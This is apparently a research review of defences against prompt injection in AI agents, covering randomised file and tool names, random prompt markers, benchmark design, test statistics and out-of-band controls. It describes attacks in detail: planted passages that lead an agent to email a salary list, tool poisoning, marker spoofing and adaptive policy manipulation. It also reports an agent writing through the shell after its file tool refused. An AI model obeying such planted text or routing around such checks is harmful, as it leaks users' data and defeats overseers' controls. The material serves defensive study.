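To test the salary example, researchers could build a small mock company. It would have a project folder with a dozen reports, a finance folder with an invented salary list, an email tool, and a mailbox for the supplier. One report would contain the planted passage. Each session would start from a fresh copy and use either ordinary or random names, with or without tools for listing and searching files.

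When the agent has no listing tools, the harness gives it the names of the dozen reports along with the employee's request. The agent can still write its summary, but the name of the salary list never enters its context. The researchers would also have to remove any command-line access, because the agent could use it to list folders.

They can predict the results using the invented rates from the previous section. Those rates assume that the model obeys a literal passage 30% of the time and a descriptive one 25% of the time. With listing tools, it finds the described file 90% of the time and recovers from a failed path 50% of the time. This example also assumes that, without listing tools, the model correctly guesses the ordinary path from a description 20% of the time.

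| Names and tools | Literal passage | Descriptive passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, listing | 30% | 22.5% |
| Random names, listing | 15% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary names, no listing | 30% | 5% |
| Random names, no listing | about 0% | about 0% |

For the descriptive passage, removing the listing tools accounts for most of the fall from 22.5% to zero, and random names only prevent the remaining lucky guesses. Researchers who tested only two setups, ordinary names with listing tools and random names without them, would wrongly credit randomisation with the whole fall.

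Every task and passage should run in all four set-ups with the same model version and harness. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 attacks that had worked in a simple research harness on Claude Code and Codex, keeping the model, task and attack text unchanged, and only 22% worked again. Some might also have failed on a second try in the original harness, but the drop is large enough to distort a comparison between set-ups that use different harnesses.

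The limit on steps and spending also needs to be generous. Random names may make the agent search for longer, so a tight limit could end the session before the theft and make the defence look more effective than it is. In INFUSE, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in only 3.2% of runs, but a spending limit had cut runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that figure as evidence of robustness.

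Another control checks whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo also runs each attacker's goal as an ordinary request from the user. Here, the employee would openly ask the agent to email the salary list to the test mailbox. If the agent still can't find the file under its random name, the defence lowers the descriptive attack's success rate by also stopping the agent from finding the file for the employee.

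Researchers testing a defence against an optimising attacker should randomise the layout again for every attempt. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the tool calls it was supposed to cause and let it see the victim's output. If the names stayed the same, such a model would soon learn the current aliases, and the test would then measure an attacker who already knows them. Researchers should withhold the aliases, use the search to select the best passages, and then test those passages in new sessions that were not part of the search.

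### What to record in each session

An attack can fail at delivery, obedience, existence, permission or return, so the log should record each one separately. Suppose two models face the same literal passage under random names, without listing tools:

| Number of sessions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in the context | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model tried to open the named file | 300 | 3 |
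| Address was valid | 0 | 0 |
| File reached the mailbox | 0 | 0 |

Both attack success rates are 0%. Randomisation stopped 300 attempts by Model A, while Model B nearly always ignored or refused the instruction. If a report gave only the final rate, readers would credit randomisation for attacks that failed because of Model B's own behaviour.

A permission rule that forbids the email tool from sending anything outside the company would block the theft under any file name. The log should note whether each call used a valid path, tool name or endpoint, even when a permission rule blocks the call. If the agent tries an invalid path and then finds the file by searching, the log should contain both calls.

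The harness can determine exactly which addresses were valid, but it is harder to judge whether the agent obeyed the injection. An agent might search for the salary list and then stop. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use two scores. A language model reads the whole session and counts any attempt to follow the injection, even a failed one, while a program checks for concrete effects such as a changed file. Across undefended runs, the model's score averaged 19.6% and the program's 15.4%.

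Those scores don't always show whether the agent obeyed the injected instruction. The program sometimes counted something the agent would have done anyway, and the language model missed attempts that human readers noticed. In one sample, it failed to flag 24 of the 60 sessions in which the readers thought the agent had complied. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower. Researchers testing random names should rely on tool-call logs where they can and have people read a sample of the remaining sessions.

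### Legitimate tasks and false alarms

Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility in two ways. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked sessions in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Testers need both, because an agent that stops when it sees an injection prevents the attack but doesn't complete the user's task.

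A defence can reduce successful attacks partly by making the agent less capable. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues measured 74% utility without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. The search attack succeeded least often against PIGuard on that model, but few companies would accept losing almost half of the tasks their agent could do.

The ordinary tasks should include those that random names are most likely to disrupt. A report might refer to another file by its real path, or the employee might describe a file only vaguely. The agent might also have to save a document for a colleague or continue work from an earlier session. Testers can compare steps and tokens as well as completion, since an agent may finish a task under random names but need twice as many calls.

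Ji and colleagues complain that developers tend to neglect false positives. If the harness uses decoy addresses, the test should count separately how many clean sessions and how many attacks trigger an alarm. Several alarms in one session should count as one, because a single copying mistake could trigger them all.

### How many sessions are enough

Each session with a fresh layout counts as one independent trial. A thousand attempts in one session share the same aliases, so a single leak could affect them all. Sammartino and Pasquini's memory tests had the same limitation.

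Suppose each session has the same probability p of a successful attack. The probability of seeing no successes in n independent sessions is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an attack never succeeds in 100 test sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3%, falling to about 0.3% if it never succeeds in 1,000. If a company's agent then read the same passage in 10,000 sessions, these upper bounds would correspond to about 300 and 30 thefts, respectively. Even at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

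Nguyen and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a common two-sided method that gives slightly higher limits of 3.7% and 0.38% for the same two tests. The Wilson method also explains Rassul and Rashid's upper limit of 0.79% for false alarms in 485 runs, where 3/n would give 0.62%.

The same formula shows how little the test of Model B says about random names. Only sessions in which the model tried the address test whether that address works. For Model A, no valid addresses in 300 tries gives an upper bound of about 1%. For Model B, none in three tries gives an upper bound of 63%. (The exact equation is necessary here, because 3/n works only when n is fairly large.)

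Test sessions check for mistakes that the calculated odds of guessing an alias don't account for, such as a harness that still accepts real paths or returns them in error messages. Confirming those odds for a 64-bit alias would take an impractical number of sessions.

Detecting a modest improvement takes many sessions. In the earlier example, randomisation reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 30% to 22.5%. Researchers would need about 540 sessions with each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

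Testers should also vary the planted passage, because 1,000 sessions with one wording give an upper bound on the attack's success rate only for that wording. Fifty passages with 20 sessions each would be more informative. Sessions that share a passage tend to have the same outcome, so the analysis should group sessions by passage, which raises the upper bound above 3/n.

### Using existing benchmarks

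AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attack. Its tool names appear to be fixed, since each attacker's goal comes with a reference list of the calls that would achieve it. To randomise the names, researchers could add an alias table between the model and the tools. They could keep the existing scoring, which checks the final state of the simulated mailboxes and accounts.

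Testing a randomisation defence also requires new attacks, because renaming the tools would probably have little effect on the standard ones. AgentDojo's published examples of attackers' goals mostly describe an action, such as sending a security code to an outside address, without naming the tool. Some of Nasr and colleagues' successful passages name a tool exactly, and one gives the number of a file to delete, while others just ask for an email.

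Debenedetti and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker gets the user's or the model's name wrong. Their attack on GPT-4o succeeded 45.8% of the time when it used neither name and 47.7% when it used both correctly. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. These names aren't addresses, but the result suggests that an outdated path might also make the model less likely to obey the injected instructions. Recording whether the model obeys, separately from whether the attack succeeds, would show any such effect.

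The INFUSE benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, and the agent's workspace is always at `/app`. Researchers could mount it at a random path, but every command starts in the workspace folder, so relative paths would still work. Many attacks target files with conventional names that are hard to change, such as `.bashrc` and `requirements.txt`. The agent's only tool is a command line that can list folders, so researchers would have to replace it to test an agent without listing tools.

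*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) has 2,254 generated test cases for agents based on OpenClaw. A script creates the workspace for each case, and any path in the user's messages must exist there, so the paths are probably the same every time a case runs. To randomise them, researchers would have to change the script and the messages together, but leave the old paths in any attack that names them literally.

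ASEval classifies each session as triggered, refused, evasive or clarifying. If randomisation works, an agent that obeys an injected instruction will use an address that no longer exists. ASEval has no label for this outcome, but it records every tool call, so researchers could add one.

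## What experiments with randomised names and markers have found

No published experiment appears to have given an agent's files, tools or endpoints new random names each session and then tested the agent against prompt injection. The nearest experiments renamed tools once, or put random markers around untrusted text. They provide only indirect evidence, because their attackers rarely needed to know a secret address.

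### Renaming tools when the attacker supplies one

In *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, Greta Dolcetti, Giulio Zizzo and Sergio Maffeis tested three attacks and eight defences on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 172 requests from a public test of tool calling. For each request, it had to choose one of several tools and fill in the arguments. The model saw the code of each tool.

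All three attacks tried to make the model call a malicious tool whose code would delete a database table. *Direct injection* put a fake administrator's message in the user's request, together with a definition of the malicious tool. *Simple tool poisoning* added the malicious tool to the list and put an instruction to call it in every tool description. *Renaming tool poisoning* did the same, but its descriptions also referred the model to a particular variable in the tools' code, where the attacker had hidden a second instruction.

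The researchers designed a defence called *tool obfuscation* against renaming tool poisoning. It replaces the names of tools and of the functions and variables in their code, and keeps a record of the original names, much like an alias table. These are the results without and then with the defence:

| | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Granite 3.2 8B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection succeeded | 94%, then 87% | 58%, then 87% | 56%, then 55% | 0%, then 0% |
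| Simple tool poisoning succeeded | 95%, then 94% | 23%, then 38% | 12%, then 28% | 51%, then 19% |
| Renaming tool poisoning succeeded | 74%, then 35% | 2%, then 3% | 1%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Correct calls without an attack | 92%, then 92% | 66%, then 48% | 84%, then 84% | 78%, then 80% |

The renaming tool poisoning attack worked well only on Qwen3, where the defence cut its success rate by about half. The attacker's text referred to a variable by name, and the defence changed that name, so the reference no longer matched. The poisoned descriptions also contained a plain instruction to call the malicious tool. That instruction didn't depend on the variable, which may be why the attack still worked 35% of the time.

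The defence did little against direct injection on Qwen3 and seems to have made things worse on Llama. This may be because the defence gave the legitimate tools meaningless names, while the malicious tool, defined in the user's request, kept a readable one. Dolcetti and colleagues did not test this explanation. Llama also made far fewer correct calls when there was no attack, so it probably had trouble with the new names in general. Each test used 172 requests, so changes as large as Llama's are unlikely to be due to chance.

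None of this tests whether a secret address protects anything, because the attacker supplied the malicious tool and chose its name, so there was nothing to learn or guess. Of the five attackers in the previous section, this is closest to the one who already has the current address. To steal the salary list, by contrast, the supplier needs a file and an email tool that already belong to the company. The researchers also don't describe the new names as random or say they change between sessions.

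Another of their defences had a second model rewrite each tool description from the tool's code, which removed the attacker's instructions. Both kinds of tool poisoning then failed every time on all four models. Direct injection still succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen3, because it arrived in the user's request, not a tool description. Removing the planted text worked much better against tool poisoning than changing the names.

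### Keyed hashes in tool names

Dolcetti and colleagues also tested their *watermarking* defence, which adds a keyed hash to each legitimate tool's name. The models still chose the malicious tool about as often as before. Qwen3 chose it in 92% of direct injection attempts and 95% of simple tool poisoning attempts. But the harness flagged every such call before the tool could run, because the tool's name had no valid hash.

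This is good evidence for a check outside the model, because the check worked even when the attack had completely misled the model. An alias table would have much the same effect. Neither defense helps if a malicious tool is already installed when the harness registers the legitimate ones.

The check also does not prevent misuse of a legitimate tool, because a model that follows a request to email the salary list will call the real email tool with the correct hash.

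The harness wrongly flagged 1% of clean interactions on Qwen3, 50% on Llama, 2% on Granite 3.2 and 3% on Granite 3.3. Llama's rate was high because of its copying mistakes. Even 1% is too high for an alarm that someone has to investigate, since real attacks are rare enough that most alarms would be false. A false flag matters less if the harness returns an error and lets the model try again.

### Renamed tools in existing benchmarks

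More recently, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested how much measured attack success rates depend on tool names. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, they renamed tools in three benchmarks while keeping the attacks the same, and ran agents 28,904 times in total.

Their test on AgentDojo is the most relevant to the salary example, because the attacker in AgentDojo has to misuse an ordinary tool that the user also needs. The researchers gave that tool a more threatening name and description and left the planted text unchanged. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 22.7% before the change and 22.2% after it, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −3.7 to +2.5 percentage points. When they changed only the spelling or punctuation of names, the rate fell by 0.9 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

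Renaming the tool made practically no difference, as expected when an attacker describes an action and leaves the agent to find the tool. This is probably the closest published measurement of a descriptive attack on a renamed tool, but it covers only four attacker goals and one older model, and the new names were readable words instead of random strings.

Renaming the tool may have made the agent worse at legitimate tasks that needed it. The agent's completion rate on those tasks fell from 33.9% to 28.6%. But its score on tasks that didn't use the tool rose by about as much, which the renaming can't explain, so Karamchandani and colleagues treat the drop as only suggestive.

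In Agent Security Bench, the attacker supplies a malicious tool, often with a revealing name such as `DNSPoisoning`. The researchers replaced these names with harmless-sounding ones such as `DNSConfiguration`. The attack success rate rose from 36.7% to 48.3% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, counting only runs in which the agent never refused. The researchers also updated the tool's name in the planted text, so the attacker always had the current name.

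A harness that replaces every tool name with a random string would remove the same warning sign. The loss is probably small, because an attacker who chooses the tool's name can pick a harmless-sounding one. Still, it is a reason to check whether random names make some attacks easier, as they may have done on Llama.

The third benchmark, MCPTox, hides instructions in the descriptions of tools with short, neutral names such as `stone`. On GPT-5-mini, threatening names reduced the attack success rate from 32.0% to 21.0%. Neutral names that matched the threatening ones in length, capitalisation and number of tokens reduced the rate by 8.5 percentage points on their own. The matched names had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 4.5.

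None of these names was a secret from the attacker, so a longer and more complicated name can apparently reduce an attack's success by its appearance alone. A test of random aliases therefore needs a control in which the aliases have the same form but the attacker knows them. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of unfamiliar-looking names for the effect of secrecy. Small differences may also be noise, since two sets of MCPTox runs with identical inputs gave success rates about two percentage points apart on GPT-5-mini.

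### Random markers around the user's text

Some applications put the user's text between markers, such as a pair of brackets, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. If the markers never change, an attacker can write the closing marker and then add instructions that seem to come from the developer. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* describes a defence called Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), which picks a pair of markers at random from a list of 84 for each request.

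An attacker who wants to fake the end of the user's text has to write the right marker in advance, just as a literal reference to a file has to contain the right path, although a marker doesn't select a file or a tool. Randomising markers has an advantage over randomising file paths, because the model can look up a file's alias for the attacker but can't insert a missing marker into text the attacker has already written.

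The researchers tested early markers against strong attacks, discarded the weak markers and had a language model write variations on the rest. The best markers were long rows of ordinary keyboard symbols with a label such as BEGIN, while emoji markers did worse.

They then ran 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds against an agent that summarised text, with five attempts at each. The attacks succeeded in 1.8% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B.

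These rates are low, but the paper gives no results for the same attacks with one fixed marker or with no defence, so it doesn't show how much the randomness contributed. The wording of the accompanying instructions clearly mattered, because in a separate test on GPT-3.5 the attack success rate varied between 21% and 95% when the instructions were reworded and the list of markers stayed the same.

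Some of the attacks didn't need to break out of the markers, so they could work without the secret value, as attacks that use a descriptive reference can. Role-playing attacks, which persuade the model to adopt a character without rules, succeeded in 33.4% of attempts on Llama, while attacks that used special characters to disrupt the prompt's structure succeeded in only 0.4%.

The paper deals with an attacker who knows the list of markers by calculation and not by experiment. If the list has n pairs, and an attack with the wrong marker still works with average probability q, the chance of success is

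P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

With 84 pairs and q = 5%, P is about 6.1%. A longer list makes the first term smaller, but P never falls below about 5%, because q doesn't depend on the number of markers. Longer aliases have the same limitation against an attacker who describes the target.

The formula also assumes the attacker makes one guess per attempt. An attacker who has read the public source code could put all 84 closing markers in a single message, and one of them would be correct. The model might not be fooled by such an odd message, but nobody has reported trying it. The researchers left adaptive attacks to future work, so their test most closely represents an attacker who knows only the public defaults.

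### New markers for every request

Another weakness of a fixed list is that an attacker can reuse a marker leaked in one reply whenever that marker comes up again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) found that PPA used one pair up to eight times in 100 requests. The paper's version creates new markers for each request from the current time, a session identifier and a random value, so there is no list to learn. Each marker contains 24 hexadecimal characters, or 96 bits, which makes guessing one impractical.

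In tests with fixed attack texts on Llama 3.3 70B, an attack with disguised spelling and an urgent tone succeeded in 88 of 100 runs against the old version and 38 of 100 against the new one. Another attack's successes fell from 9 to none. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the disguised attack's successes fell from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance.

Dorzhiev and Liu also tried 14 other inputs, with 30 runs for each version. An attack that splits its instruction into several parts fell from 26 successes to 4. An attack that combined several techniques fell from 12 to 6, but this could also be chance. They give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for these tests, but their own formula gives about 17 for 30 runs.

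The attack's success rate may have fallen from 88% to 38% because of how the new markers look, rather than because they change more often. No marker leaked in any of those runs, so the improvement didn't come from stopping an attacker from reusing one. The new markers look different from the old ones and may mark the boundary more clearly. Researchers could check this by using one pair of the new markers for every request. If the attack still succeeded only 38% of the time, the markers' appearance would explain the improvement.

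Two of the other attacks tried to make the model reveal its markers. One inserted fake markers into the text, and the model repeated the real ones in 47% of runs with the old version and in none with the new version. The other asked the model to repeat its markers, and the model did so in every run with both versions.

Neither attack used the information it obtained. The design makes a leaked marker useless in the next request, but no experiment measured how much an attacker gains from reusing one under the old version. The paper describes an attacker with an expired address but does not test one.

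A model that repeats its markers on request might repeat its aliases too. If aliases last a whole session, a leaked one would keep working until the session ended. To use it, an attacker would need to see the reply and get new text into the same session, which the supplier in the salary example can't easily do.

Dorzhiev and Liu also recommend adding a secret key, because anyone who reads the inputs in a log can recalculate the markers. The new markers take at most a few milliseconds to create, and they seem to do no harm to ordinary work. Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the attack tests, also judged the answers to 100 legitimate requests, giving them an average of 5.00 out of 5 with the new markers and 4.96 with no defence. Random aliases may interfere more with ordinary work, because the model has to copy an alias exactly every time it uses a tool, whereas it only has to read a marker.

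### Attackers who know the right names

AgentDojo provides some early evidence on what an attacker gains from knowing details of the victim. Its standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and addresses the model. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues compared versions with the right names, the wrong names and no names at all. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, repeated the comparison with attacks that steal personal data during banking tasks. Both groups used GPT-4o:

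| Names in the planted text | Attack success rate, 2024 | Attack success rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |

In 2024, including both correct names made the attack succeed in only about 12 more of the 629 test cases, which could be chance. A wrong name reduced its success by far more, so an attacker who wasn't sure of the names would have done better to leave them out.

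The later experiment found a smaller penalty. A wrong name lowered the attack's success rate by 1.6 percentage points, while two correct names raised it by 4.1. The main experiment in that paper used 64 combinations of 16 user tasks and four versions of the attack. If the comparison of names used the same 64, a difference of 1.6 points is a single case. The result weakens the case that a wrong detail by itself makes a model much less likely to obey, but it doesn't refute the earlier experiment, which used different tasks and attacks.

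Newer models may ignore this attack. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a test on 10 AgentDojo tasks with four attempts at each. The planted message used the right names for the user and the model, but none of the tested models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, carried out its instructions. The same models did act on a different kind of planted instruction. Researchers would need an attack that sometimes works on these models before they could measure how much correct names help it.

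Knowing a correct name, such as the user's, can only help an attacker make the message more convincing, so that the model is more likely to obey it. A file path also determines whether the resulting call finds anything. An attacker may therefore gain almost nothing from the user's name and still depend entirely on the path.

*PolicySniff* (2026) makes a similar point about approval rules, which determine whether an agent must ask before it acts. AgentDojo's result doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing those rules. To find out, researchers would have to run the same injection on the same systems with and without the information. The same comparison would work for file paths.

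### What remains untested

The controlled experiment outlined in the previous section is the most basic test still missing. Without it, there is no published figure for how often an agent that fails to open a path then finds the randomly renamed file by searching. If this happens often, randomising paths would provide little protection, even against exploits written for the old names.

Nobody appears to have tested an attacker who tries an alias from an old transcript in a later session, or one who learns an alias and uses it in the same session. No experiment has used an automated search to find wording that defeats random names. None of these studies randomised an agent's endpoints, such as ports and internal URLs.

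It is also largely unknown how much random names impair legitimate work. Dolcetti and colleagues found accuracy losses ranging from zero to 18 points, but only on small models that had to make a single call. A capable model might handle random names easily, or it might make occasional copying mistakes that add up over the dozens of calls in a long task. Companies may have tested this privately, since an agent's developer could run the test in an afternoon with an existing set of tasks.

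## Hiding addresses from the model and checking permission outside it

An agent that can look up the current names will use them for anyone whose instructions it follows, including an attacker. Developers can hide the addresses, or the attacker's text, from the model that chooses the tool calls. They can also have ordinary software decide whether to allow each call, which doesn't depend on keeping the addresses secret.

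### Opaque handles and the confused deputy

An *opaque handle* is a token that the model can pass to a tool without seeing the address it stands for. The aliases in an alias table are already opaque handles, since only the harness can map them to real paths.

In the salary example, suppose the agent has found the salary list under the handle `f_41c7d09be6528a3f`. It obeys the supplier's passage and calls the email tool with that handle as the attachment. The harness looks up the handle, opens the real file and sends it to the supplier. The supplier now has the salaries, even though the handle kept the path `finance/salaries.xlsx` hidden from both the model and the supplier.

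This is a case of the *confused deputy*, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to certain system files, and a user named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler overwrote the billing data, which the user had no permission to change. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, classify indirect prompt injection as the same problem, because untrusted text gets the agent to use the authority it holds for its user.

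### Credential injection

Hiding a value from the model helps most when an attacker could use that value elsewhere. For example, an API key, a secret string that identifies an account to an online service, works from any computer, while a file path is no use to a supplier who cannot get into the company's systems.

Agents can often read keys stored in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to each program. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents, all running on the same model, and asked each to read a secret from another program's environment. OpenAI's Codex CLI printed the secret in all five runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in four of five. Google's Gemini CLI masked it every time, but no software check required the model to do so.

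NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets in a way that keeps them from the agent. One method uses a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the agent's network requests:

1. The agent sends a request with a placeholder where the key should go.
2. The proxy checks that the destination is the service the key belongs to.
3. It inserts the real key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the service's reply to the agent.

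Without the second step, an attacker could have the agent contact the attacker's own server, and the proxy would deliver the key there.

The key no longer appears in the context, so no instruction can make the model reveal it, but the agent can still use it. If the key permits deleting customer records, an agent that obeys a planted instruction to delete them will succeed, because the proxy adds the key to that request too. Preventing this requires a key with fewer permissions or a proxy that refuses such requests.

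A proxy can also control which account the agent uses. In the Claude Cowork theft, the planted text supplied the attacker's API key, so the stolen file went to the attacker's account. A proxy that replaced every key with the user's own would have sent the file to the user's account instead. This would have worked even if the attacker had known exactly how the proxy operated.

### Planning without reading the documents

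Simon Willison's *dual-model pattern*, proposed in 2023, hides the attacker's text from the model that chooses tool calls. This planning model reads the user's request, while a separate model with no tools reads documents. Ordinary software passes results between them as variables, and the planning model receives each variable's name but not its contents.

The employee's request would run as follows:

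1. The planning model writes a plan to open each file in the project folder, have the reading model summarise it, and show the employee the combined result.
2. The software opens the supplier's report and gives the text to the reading model.
3. The reading model may obey the planted passage, but all it can do is return text.
4. The software stores that text as `$summary_3` and continues with the plan.

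No step opens the finance folder or sends an email. The attack fails whether the passage names the salary list or only describes it, because the model that reads the passage cannot look anything up. The variable names don't have to be random or secret.

The supplier can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the reading model write that a late project is on schedule. The supplier can also provide a value that a legitimate plan uses. If the employee asks the agent to send the salary list to the auditor named in the supplier's report, the plan includes the file and the email tool, and the supplier can redirect the list just by writing a different address beside the auditor's name.

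*CaMeL*, a system published in 2025, adds a check for this. Its planning model writes a short program, and a custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks those records against a policy before each tool call. In the auditor example, it could detect that the recipient's address came from an outside document and refuse to send the file, or ask the employee first.

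*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews CaMeL's published results. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways information could still leak indirectly. For instance, a program that contacts a website only when a private figure exceeds some limit reveals something about the figure without sending it.

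### Names that grant access

A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A document link that gives access to anyone who has it works in much the same way. The link has to be unguessable, and leaking it gives away access.

A random name that only hides a file is a much weaker defence, because the name doesn't control who can open the file. The agent runs with the employee's permissions, so it can open the salary list whatever the file is called.

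An alias table can work either way, depending on what the harness puts in it. If the table contains everything the employee can open, the aliases only hide. If it contains just the dozen project reports, and the agent has no other way to reach files, an alias is the agent's permission to open a report. The salary list then has no valid name at all:

| Files in the table | Names | Passage with the old path | Passage with a description |
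|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the employee can open | Ordinary | Can work | Can work |
| Everything the employee can open | Random | Fails unless the agent then searches | Can work |
| Project reports only | Ordinary | Fails | Fails |
| Project reports only | Random | Fails | Fails |

With a limited table, ordinary names protect the salary list just as well as random ones. Random names are necessary when several agents share one file server that opens a file for anyone who presents its name. An agent could guess that another agent's file is named `report_4`, but it could not guess a 64-bit alias.

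An agent with a limited table can still be misused. The supplier's passage could contain a request for the other eleven project reports, which the agent is allowed to read. Preventing that misuse requires a rule about where the agent may send their contents.

### Rules for access, data and network traffic

Two old principles of computer security apply directly to agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines *least privilege* as granting only the rights a task needs, and *complete mediation* as checking every attempt to use a resource, including repeated ones.

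AgentSandbox, a proposed design, creates a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the data the task requires and discards it afterwards. A permanent agent keeps the user's personal information and has no direct contact with outside services. An agent created to summarise the project folder would receive the salary list only if the component that selects the data made a mistake. This could happen because the component follows prompts that the system refines by trial and error. A separate firewall applies fixed rules to everything the temporary agent sends or receives.

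*Information-flow rules* restrict what an agent may do based on what it has read. Narisetty and colleagues trace them to a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. A program that reads untrusted data becomes less trusted and may no longer carry out actions reserved for trusted programs. Under such a rule, the agent could no longer email outsiders once it opened the supplier's report, however the supplier worded the passage.

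The rule would also block the employee's own request to send the supplier some comments on the report. CaMeL is less restrictive because it labels each value separately, so an email that comes entirely from the employee's words can still go out. A checker added to an ordinary agent can't be this precise, because it can inspect the finished tool call but can't trace which text the model used to write the arguments.

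Network limits control which computers the agent can reach. NVIDIA recommends allowing connections only to approved destinations. It also recommends restricting DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, because attackers can hide stolen data in the names a program looks up. A network limit alone would not stop the supplier, since the email tool would normally send through the company's approved mail server, so the tool also needs its own rule about recipients.

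### Three tests for an enforcing mechanism

A good rule is of little use if the agent can get around the software that applies it. Li and colleagues went through 116 mechanisms found in operating systems, looked for an equivalent in today's agents, and found none for 65 of them. They judged whether a protection really enforces anything by three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972:

- *Non-bypassable*: it checks every relevant access.
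- *Tamper-proof*: the program it controls cannot change it.
- *Verifiable*: it is small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct.

A prompt instruction to stay in one folder fails all three criteria, because the model may ignore it, planted text can override it, and nobody can prove how the model will respond to it. Li and colleagues judged that a sandbox around the whole agent meets all three.

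Their experiments also show how an agent can get around a check outside the model. They asked each of the three coding agents to write a file outside its project folder. In the most permissive mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused, but a command typed into the shell (the command line) could write to the same place. When a real model was in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. It did this to complete the task it had been given, without any prompting from an attacker.

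In the stricter modes, attacks got past neither Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox nor Claude Code's approval prompt. The experiment had only five runs, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeed, so the results show that the gap exists but not how much attackers gain from it.

According to NVIDIA, such gaps are common because the agent's own software can't see or control what a program does after a tool starts it, whereas operating-system rules apply to every program in the sandbox. An alias table built into the file tool would have the same weakness.

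Li and colleagues don't assess address randomisation, which is not among their 116 mechanisms. They mention ASLR only once, when comparing indirect prompt injection to attacks that take control of what a program does next. They list ASLR as one of the standard defences against those attacks but don't propose an equivalent for agents.

The three tests establish whether a mechanism enforces its rule, not whether the rule would stop an attack. A well-built alias table might pass all three, since every call would go through it, the agent could not edit it, and the lookup is only a few lines of code. But its rule is only that a call must contain a current name, and an agent with a folder listing can always satisfy that.

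### An adaptive test of rules outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get around *Progent*, a defence that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a policy. Ordinary software enforces the policy, but a language model writes it and can loosen it as tool results arrive, so an attacker can try to manipulate the model into loosening it.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote the policies. It attempted eight user tasks in each of three parts of AgentDojo, combined with every available attack goal, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the policy-writing model would permit it. These are the average results:

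| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average. The Progent paper had reported similar success rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for its own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o.

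The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the attacks on them never worked even without a defence. In the case the researchers examined, the agent read the planted instruction but answered only the user's question about a calendar. Without the office tasks, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Its milder wording was meant to persuade the policy-writing model, but Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made the agent less likely to obey. They did not test the same text against the undefended agent. A success rate well below 25.8% in that test would mean that the wording caused part of the reduction credited to Progent.

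They used a single handwritten template, not an automated search like that of Nasr and colleagues. They also did not test an attack that uses only calls the policy already permits. For example, if the employee has asked the agent to email a summary to the supplier, the supplier's passage could contain an instruction to include salary figures in that email. The tool and the recipient would both be legitimate, and Progent does not track where the email's contents came from.

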